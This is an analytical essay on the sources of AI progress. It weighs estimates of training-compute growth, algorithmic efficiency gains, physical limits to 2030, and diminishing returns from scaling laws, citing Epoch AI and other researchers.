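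Both endpoints of the 5,000-fold rise in compute are doubtful. It starts from Llama 2 70B, which took about 8e23 FLOP, but GPT-4, released four months earlier, took about 25 times as much. It ends with GPT-4.5, which the study puts at 4e27 FLOP, eight times the 5e26 that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 used slightly less compute than Grok 4. On those figures, frontier compute grew about 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, in just under two years. With a shared gain of 7.5-fold, compute would account for about 60% of the combined growth, measured in powers of ten, compared with about 80% on the study's figures.

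Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from lifearchitect.ai, which made DeepSeek V3 the last frontier model. Compute still contributed most, at +1.5 against +0.7 for shared progress. (The total they print, +2.5, matches neither the parts nor the scores.) But they put DeepSeek V3 at about 6e25 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives if N includes all 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and with that number the rule gives about 3e24, roughly four times Llama 2's compute. At the same β, compute's contribution falls to about +0.5, less than that of shared progress. Correcting the input would also change β, so a proper answer would require rerunning the regression.

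Compute was probably still the largest single factor at the actual frontier in those years, but the 80–90% figure is too high to use in a forecast. Similar regressions can also be circular, because some compute estimates come from the scores they are supposed to explain. Epoch AI, for instance, inferred the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark results.

### GPT-5 and the break in the trend

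Each generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue that trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which had met with disappointment when it came out that February, but it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

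Epoch AI explains this by a change in which stage of training gained most from extra compute. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found post-training methods that taught models to reason at length, which made a small post-training budget far more productive. By a rough estimate, a developer could then match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

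That shows why GPT-5 could be smaller, but OpenAI might have got a better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't do this because it lacked the time. Post-training a large model requires many experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a small one, and suitable training tasks that people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

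The episode is evidence against measuring compute by the final training run, because a forecaster who ranked the two models by training FLOP would have put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 was not the only exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about five-fold a year. Progress did not slow to match. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

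The evidence better supports the broader claim about compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but probably more to develop.

Epoch AI also expected the break to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow ten-fold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, after which further increases would noticeably raise total training compute. The next flagship model would therefore probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless good data or training tasks ran short.

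### What the models of 2026 show

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, seems to fit that prediction. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says the model came from the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but he declines to discuss the model's size or architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave a figure of about 100,000, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. The article at one point describes the 100,000 as server racks, which must be a mistake, since each rack holds 72 GPUs and the total would be many times the capacity of any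 known data centre.

Estimating training compute from a chip count also requires the length of the run and the utilization. Astra's chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and are a little over twice as fast as H100s. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 35% model FLOP utilization, they would perform about 6e26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 used. A run half as long would perform about 3e26 FLOP, which might be less than GPT-4.5 used.

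Even if Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5, that would not show that training compute is growing at its old rate again. At five-fold annual growth from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, training compute would reach about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026. The same 100,000 chips would need about 16 months to reach that figure, or eight months if they used 8-bit numbers throughout. OpenAI may have used considerably more than 100,000 chips, but it has not said so.

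In October 2026, no reliable estimate of training compute was known for Astra or any other closed frontier model of that year. None appears among the titles listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* up to 18 November. The five-fold trend is therefore based on older models and on models whose developers disclose more, and it may have changed without anyone outside the companies being able to tell.

### Limits on growth to 2030

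In its 2024 study, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 and concluded that about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study estimated each limit separately. (Training data is another possible limit, and it bears more on what extra compute buys.)

| Limit | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
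|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Communication delays | Depends on batch size and network | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, the move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the increase in power to about 200-fold, for a total of roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States could generate that much, but delivering it to one place would be difficult because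 new transmission lines take about ten years to complete and a new power plant can wait five years for a grid connection.

The same run would need chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. If one developer can obtain a fifth of production, factories must supply the equivalent of about 100 million. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30–100% a year, limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit.

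Communication delays also limit training, but at a larger scale. Developers train a model on one batch of text at a time. Many chips can share a batch, but the calculation must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, before the next batch can start. Even among eight closely linked chips, this takes at least 110 microseconds per layer. Larger batches spread the delay over more text, but beyond a certain size they hardly speed up learning, which limits how much training fits into nine months. Training can still be spread over distant sites. Synchronising each update around a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres would take 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days.

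The 2024 study ranked power as the first limit developers would meet and chip production as the second. Epoch AI's researchers have since become less worried about power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes an argument from December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and a finding from March 2026 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025.

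Construction time could slow growth even where supply is adequate. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each ten-fold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, but building a data centre takes one to two years and a chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next step must therefore wait longer each time. OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion, was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's estimate with the added delays was about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

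Epoch AI's limits allow training compute to grow rapidly, but more slowly than the present trend. Reaching 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 requires only three-fold annual growth from Grok 4. Five-fold growth, the present trend, would lead to 3.5e30 FLOP, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range for power. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2030 therefore assumes that developers will overcome limits that Epoch AI expected to hold.

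In the short run, developers could still enlarge their training runs considerably with existing hardware. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If its operator used the whole site for one run at 35% MFU, it could perform 4e27 FLOP in 90 days, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute. The largest runs can outpace chip sales only by taking a growing share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects the leading developers to hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

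## The view that better algorithms matter as much as compute or more

If developers' compute can one day grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips, better methods will have to provide more of the progress. Some forecasters think better methods already provide at least half of it. Ho and colleagues review several precedents from other parts of computing. Koch and colleagues compared programs for mixed-integer linear programming, a common kind of planning problem, from about 2001 and 2020. Hardware became 20 times as fast over that time, and better algorithms added a further 50-fold speedup. Another team tested solvers for SAT, a basic type of logic puzzle, and found that modern solvers on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as old solvers on modern computers.

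An AI model has no fixed problem to finish, so researchers instead track the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

### Early measurements in image recognition

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to classify images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They rebuilt popular models from public code and recorded how much training compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold over about seven years, halving roughly every 16 months, or falling 1.7-fold a year. They also found that a 2017 Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

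Hernandez and Brown's method is direct, but it tracks only one level of performance, AlexNet's, which was very low by 2019. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model, similar in form to a scaling law, to published ImageNet results at many levels of performance. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

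Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to better performance in image recognition. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Algorithms explained 25–70% of the gains, compute 30–55% and data 10–30%, so algorithms mattered roughly as much as compute.

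### Adding time to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models, of which 231, published between 2012 and 2023, came with everything the analysis needed: a date, a number of parameters, an amount of training data, and a loss on one of three standard collections of text. They then added the date to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

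L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−r_N(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−r_D(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The constants r_N and r_D describe how fast better methods shrink the two error terms when N and D stay the same. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows how much scale helps, which determines α and β. Comparing models of similar size from different years shows how much performance improves over time, which determines r_N and r_D. Ho and colleagues usually set E to zero, because their data were not enough to determine it and it hardly affected the result.

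The next step turns these constants into doubling times. A model with a fixed number of parameters doubles in effective size every (α/r_N) × ln 2 years, and a fixed dataset doubles in effective size every (β/r_D) × ln 2 years. The two gains multiply, so their rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 (made-up values), effective compute would double every eight months, because the rates add (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 doublings per month).

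Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together give 7.8 months. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed about seven-fold, which is roughly a fifth of all the algorithmic gains since 2014 on a logarithmic scale.

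The conference version of the study, which Ho and colleagues presented in December 2024, has the same central estimate but a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is odd at first sight, since a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one. Anson Ho, the lead author, gives the reason in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from February 2026: the team had recalculated the interval on updated data. He lists the range as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which is what 22 and 2 months come to. (He labels it a 95% interval, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

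Even the wider interval depends on the formula being right. In the formula, software quality depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The differences that Mertens and colleagues found between developers show that this is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could push the estimate up or down, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Ho calls the objection potentially "devastating". It is also hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of growing compute, as in the regression on 809 models.

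The long extrapolation looks even weaker. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient, but Ho and colleagues didn't observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They suspect that part of the trend comes from improvements that save more compute at larger scales.

### From a rate to a share

A halving time of eight months means that the same performance takes 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, less compute each year. To compare this with growth in physical compute, a forecaster needs logarithms, because the two factors multiply and only their logarithms add up to a total. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g_A a year and training compute by a factor g_C, then

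share from algorithms = ln g_A ÷ (ln g_A + ln g_C)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, halfway between the four-fold and five-fold rates that Epoch AI has published, and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 2.8 × 4.5, or about 12.7-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 1.04 for algorithms and 1.50 for compute, so algorithms supply 1.04 ÷ 2.54, or 41%, of the growth. Other rates of algorithmic progress change the share as follows.

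| Yearly gain from algorithms | Halving time | Growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 6.8-fold | 21% |
| 1.8-fold | 14 months | 8.1-fold | 28% |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 12.7-fold | 41% |
| 4.5-fold | 5.5 months | 20-fold | 50% |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 27-fold | 54% |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 45-fold | 60% |

Raising the estimate of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to 6-fold a year quadruples the annual growth factor for effective compute, from about 6.8 to 27, but raises the share of growth due to algorithms only from about a fifth to just over half. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that algorithms supply a substantial part of the growth and still be very unsure how fast effective compute is growing. Over five years, 6.8-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 14,000, while 27-fold growth multiplies it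 by about 14 million.

Algorithms' share of progress also depends on how fast compute grows. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips does, the same 2.8-fold algorithmic progress would account for 53% of a smaller total. This assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly with less compute, which many researchers doubt.

Ho and colleagues themselves give algorithms less credit. Using Shapley values on pairs of well-known models, they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in predicting text to larger models and datasets, and only 5–40% to better algorithms. Between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, for instance, algorithms account for about 7% of the improvement. Much of the difference comes from choosing models such as GPT-3 that were record-breaking in size, so compute grew faster within each pair than it did on average. The low figures therefore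 describe the jump to an unusually large model better than they describe progress in a typical year.

### Wentworth and Sevilla on which is faster

The best-known claim that algorithms have overtaken compute predates most of these numbers. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made it in June 2023 in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, which begins with estimates from a few years earlier that put compute far ahead. In 2018 a group at OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, while Hernandez and Brown's result implied that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every 16 months.

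Growth in training compute then slowed. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used about 6e23 FLOP in 2017, and the forecasts that Wentworth relied on put GPT-4, six years later, at only 10 to 20 times as much. In a newer study, the compute used for the largest models doubled every ten months, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months. Those rates were about equal, but Wentworth thought that algorithms had contributed more than compute in language models. He guessed that Chinchilla's method of dividing compute between parameters and data gave at least a factor of four by itself. Prompting models to reason step by step and improving fine-tuning added to that gain.

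Jaime Sevilla, one of Ho's co-authors, disputed the inputs in a later reply. He wrote that training compute was growing four-fold to five-fold a year, doubling every five or six months instead of ten, and that a dataset three times larger had recently confirmed this. He put the gain from Chinchilla at only 1.6-fold to 2-fold at the scale of current models, after correcting a mistake in the original fit, whereas Ho and colleagues give two-fold to four-fold, depending on scale. With algorithms doubling effective compute every eight months, Sevilla attributed about two-thirds of the gains from 2014 to 2023 to compute.

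He made a partial concession about techniques that developers apply after pre-training. Individual techniques were estimated to give gains equivalent to using 2 to 50 times as much compute. He thought that including these gains would make the two sides look "more evenly matched", but he considered the estimates unreliable.

Sevilla was right about compute. A later estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at 2e25 FLOP, which is about 33 times AlphaGo Zero's total and above the range Wentworth used. AlphaGo Zero was also an outlier for its time, so measuring from it to GPT-4 makes growth look too slow. Wentworth's point about methods outside pre-training has held up better. The first reasoning models appeared a little over a year after his post, and GPT-5 then surpassed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

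Readers of Wentworth's post also argued over what a trend in algorithms consists of. One objected that Chinchilla was a one-time boost, and another replied that every algorithmic improvement is. Both are correct, which makes this trend different from one in chip production. It continues only as long as researchers keep finding new improvements of similar size, and forecasters have no factory schedule from which to predict the next one.

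### An estimate from many benchmarks

Ho's 2024 study measured how well models predict text and stopped in 2023, so it missed the reasoning models. Individual benchmarks can't easily fill the gap, because models soon reach the top score and the benchmark can no longer measure progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale places a model and a benchmark at the same point if the model would score 50% on the benchmark. Benchmarks that have some models in common then connect old models to new ones that nobody tested on the same questions.

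They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The main difficulty is to separate k from b. They estimated k within model families whose members share one training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out those they believed other models had helped to train, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

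These numbers are consistent with the calculation of shares. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25, to capability each year, and better algorithms add 0.30. The sum, 0.55, matches the rate at which Ho, Denain and colleagues found the best models improving. By this estimate, algorithms have contributed slightly more than compute.

But the result depends on twelve models from one company. With k from Llama 2 alone, algorithmic progress is fourfold a year, and with k from Llama 3.1 it is 20-fold. The full range is from no progress to 50-fold. A small k means extra compute helped little, so the calculation attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the high value from Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it.

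### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest estimates measure a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), estimates that it falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

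Scher set thresholds at every five points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of benchmark scores. For each threshold, he drew a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The median slope of these lines was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. The average was 57-fold when he gave more weight to thresholds with better data. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of about 40-fold a year.

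Trend lines fitted to so few models can have very erratic slopes. Scher's range from two-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest starts at xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less, but algorithms did not improve ten-fold in that week. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which implies a rate of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

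In the discussion of Scher's post, a critic suspected that the result was due to Grok 3 and a Llama model that used a similar amount of compute. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are often trained towards popular benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. But their forecasts were similar. Scher expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, to fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic expected about 13-fold. Both thought three-fold was too low as a rate of catching up.

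Scher distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier. Suppose a company uses 1e26 FLOP to reach a capability that no earlier model had, and a year later a rival reaches it with 5e24, a 20-fold reduction. If the first company could get the same efficiency gain on its next model, 1e26 FLOP would achieve what would previously have taken 2e27. It can get that gain only if the rival's methods also help when there is no better model to imitate.

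A rival that matches a leading model with less compute often hasn't found better algorithms. It may have used distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. As with Nvidia's Minitron, the saving looks large partly because it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, which has to exist first. A rival also knows from the start that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it, so it can skip many of the experiments that failed. A forecast of how soon small companies will have today's abilities should include all of these savings, but a forecast of the best model of 2028 should leave most of them out.

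### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out. Its training took about 3e24 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level of capability fell about three-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. DeepSeek-V3 was probably the better model, which would make the true rate higher, but the GPT-4 estimate is speculative.

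The rates are harder to believe over a longer period. Ho compares DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-2, released almost six years before it. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls about 500-fold in six years, while a ten-fold reduction each year makes it fall a million-fold. The two models have much the same basic design. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and handles attention and word position differently, but Ho doubts that such changes could explain a factor of a million.

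He thinks better data explain much of the rest, and credits the argument to the researcher Beren Millidge. GPT-2 learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter and rebalance their data heavily, generate text aimed at the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars on human experts and training exercises. If he is right, "algorithmic progress" is partly a misnomer. Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate better data from better algorithms, because it counts both a cleaner dataset and a method that learns more from the same dataset as a rise in effective data. The difference matters to forecasters because companies can buy better data but have to wait for someone to think of a new architecture.

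DeepSeek's next model, R1, was V3 with added training in reasoning, and it came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at 4e24 FLOP and o1, very speculatively, at 4e25. A ten-fold saving in about four months would be a thousand-fold saving in a year, which is too fast to be a plausible trend. It reflects how quickly a follower can catch up when a leader has just shown that a new method works.

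DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models from the Qwen family. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97% and a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84%. On the harder AIME problems, R1 scored 80% and the same small model scored 29%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters kept most of R1's score on both tests. The smallest model's enormous gain in efficiency on MATH therefore largely disappears on AIME. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, guesses that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities, but he doubts that it can make up for the ten-fold gap in compute between the leading companies and those following them.

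### Estimates from 2026

More recent work has widened the disagreement. In his February 2026 post, Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls ten-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He bases this judgement on several earlier studies and says it might change from one day to the next. As a simple check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about the same compute to train but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison, which covers pre-training compute alone, suggests a fall of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

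In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach finds a much lower rate using records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, and they publish every record in full. Gundlach combines these records with the compute originally used to train GPT-2 and finds that the FLOP needed fell 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Because the competition fixes the dataset, he also adds a rough ten-fold gain from better data and better use of it, which raises the rate to 2.2-fold a year.

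These records avoid the main weakness of the regressions, because the competition holds model size and target loss constant while the methods change. But the models are tiny, and some of the winning tricks will not work on large ones. The competition also cannot measure the benefit of methods that help only at scale, or of changes made after pre-training. Gundlach's figure is therefore more convincing as a measure of small, steady improvements to pre-training than as an estimate of algorithmic progress at a frontier laboratory.

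Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of algorithm to replace language models, is the most sceptical about algorithmic progress within them. His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than ten-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He tests this on nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He divides the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips better, and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed for the same result, together by 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total and says he is no expert in training language models,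 so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible.

Byrnes also questions a much-quoted guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about four-fold a year, which would amount to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, and its utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, their work yields a real 1.5-fold gain, but a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by a constant 60% has already counted it. But Amodei has seen a leading laboratory's internal results, which Byrnes has not, and Amodei was describing the current rate, which he thought had risen since 2020.

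*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) also estimates a gain of about three-fold a year, but in inference, so it does not independently support Ho and colleagues' 2024 result, which measures something else. It tracks the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score, after removing the fall in hardware prices. It covers only open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins. Byrnes attributes most of the gain to small models distilled from ever better large ones. If he is right, that part of the gain counts as catching up.

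Reviews tend to repeat the older estimate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range of two-fold to six-fold a year from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about ten-fold a year from the combined effect of better hardware, more investment and better algorithms. It puts hardware growth at 1.5-fold and investment growth at 2.5-fold, which implies roughly 2.7-fold for algorithms. Agreement among such reviews adds little evidence, because they draw on the same few measurements.

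With compute growing 4.5-fold, algorithms and data would account for about a third of the growth in effective compute if they contribute Gundlach's 2.2-fold, and 60% if they contribute Ho's ten-fold. The claim that algorithms matter as much as compute is well within that range. The claim that they matter more requires a large contribution from post-training, but developers publish so little about the compute they use for post-training that nobody has measured a reliable trend.

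## The view that extra compute buys less and less

Forecasters have to estimate how much growth in effective compute will improve models, whether most of that growth comes from chips or algorithms. Some argue that each further multiple of compute improves models less than the one before. If they are right, the amount of unused hardware hardly matters, because a developer would gain little by using all of it.

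### Diminishing returns in the scaling law

The argument starts from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. No amount of compute can lower E, so the part a developer can influence is the sum of the other two terms, called the reducible loss. To see how fast it falls, fix the compute at C = 6ND, replace D with C/(6N), and look for the model size N that gives the lowest loss. At that size,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

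A slightly larger model would lose as much from training on fewer tokens as it gained from its extra parameters. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the best model size and amount of data for any budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues derived:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Raising N to the power α and D to the power β produces the same exponent of C in both cases, so the two terms shrink together:

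reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, αβ/(α+β) is 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss to 10^(−0.154), or about 70%, of its earlier value. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82, compared with E = 1.69 in the original fit. One of the original study's lead authors later attributed the mistake mainly to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up and so stopped too early. The new constants imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla itself did,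 whereas the old ones implied about 70.

With the new exponents, ten times the compute leaves 66% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute. Each increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss than it did with the old exponents, but the higher value of E means there is less of it to remove. From Chinchilla's scale, the next ten-fold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 with the new constants and 0.07 with the old.

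| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss left, original exponents | Reducible loss left, re-estimate | Total loss, re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.97 |
| 10 | 70% | 66% | 1.92 |
| 100 | 49% | 44% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 29% | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 24% | 19% | 1.85 |

The same formula gives the gain from using idle hardware. If a developer found half its chips idle and could use all of its chips in one run, it would double its compute and remove about 12% of the reducible loss. Raising MFU from 35% to 50% would remove about 6%. Even a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2, with eight times the compute of Grok 4, would remove only 31%.

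All of this assumes that the curve holds far beyond the training runs used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, in one test, predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. For the most distant predictions, its advantage ranged from almost nothing to about six-fold, depending on which runs were used in the fit. The best split of compute between model size and amount of training data also varies with the training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists published values of the exponent that relates the best model size to compute (C), and DeepSeek's alone range from 0.45 to 0.58 on three datasets. The general pattern, in which each step takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, is much better established than any particular percentage.

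### Why loss is not capability

Removing 12% of the reducible loss may improve a language model's usefulness more than the figure suggests. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase. A small fall in the average may come from the few places where predicting the next token requires a fact or a complete calculation.

Long tasks can also magnify small gains. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task in 37% of its attempts. Halving its error rate raises that to 61%, and cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it to 90%. The effect is weaker on real tasks, which usually leave some room to correct mistakes. A lower loss may also change nothing on tasks that a model has already mastered or can't begin to do.

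Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, call loss an imperfect proxy for performance. Loss is still useful for ranking similar models, but forecasters cannot tell from it how much more a model will be able to do.

The best available record of AI capabilities over time is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It measured a similar rate, 14 points a year, from the first reasoning models onwards. OpenAI's o1-mini held the record in September 2024 with 136.6. GPT-5 raised it to 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the length of the tasks that models can complete also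 began to increase faster in 2024, although the change was smaller.

This steady rise is consistent with diminishing returns to compute, because the inputs grew exponentially over the same period. If the largest training runs grow five-fold a year, each year's 14 points take five times as much compute as the previous year's. Epoch AI itself describes large advances as the result of exponentially larger investments. If limits on power or chips slow the growth in compute, the index should rise more slowly, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

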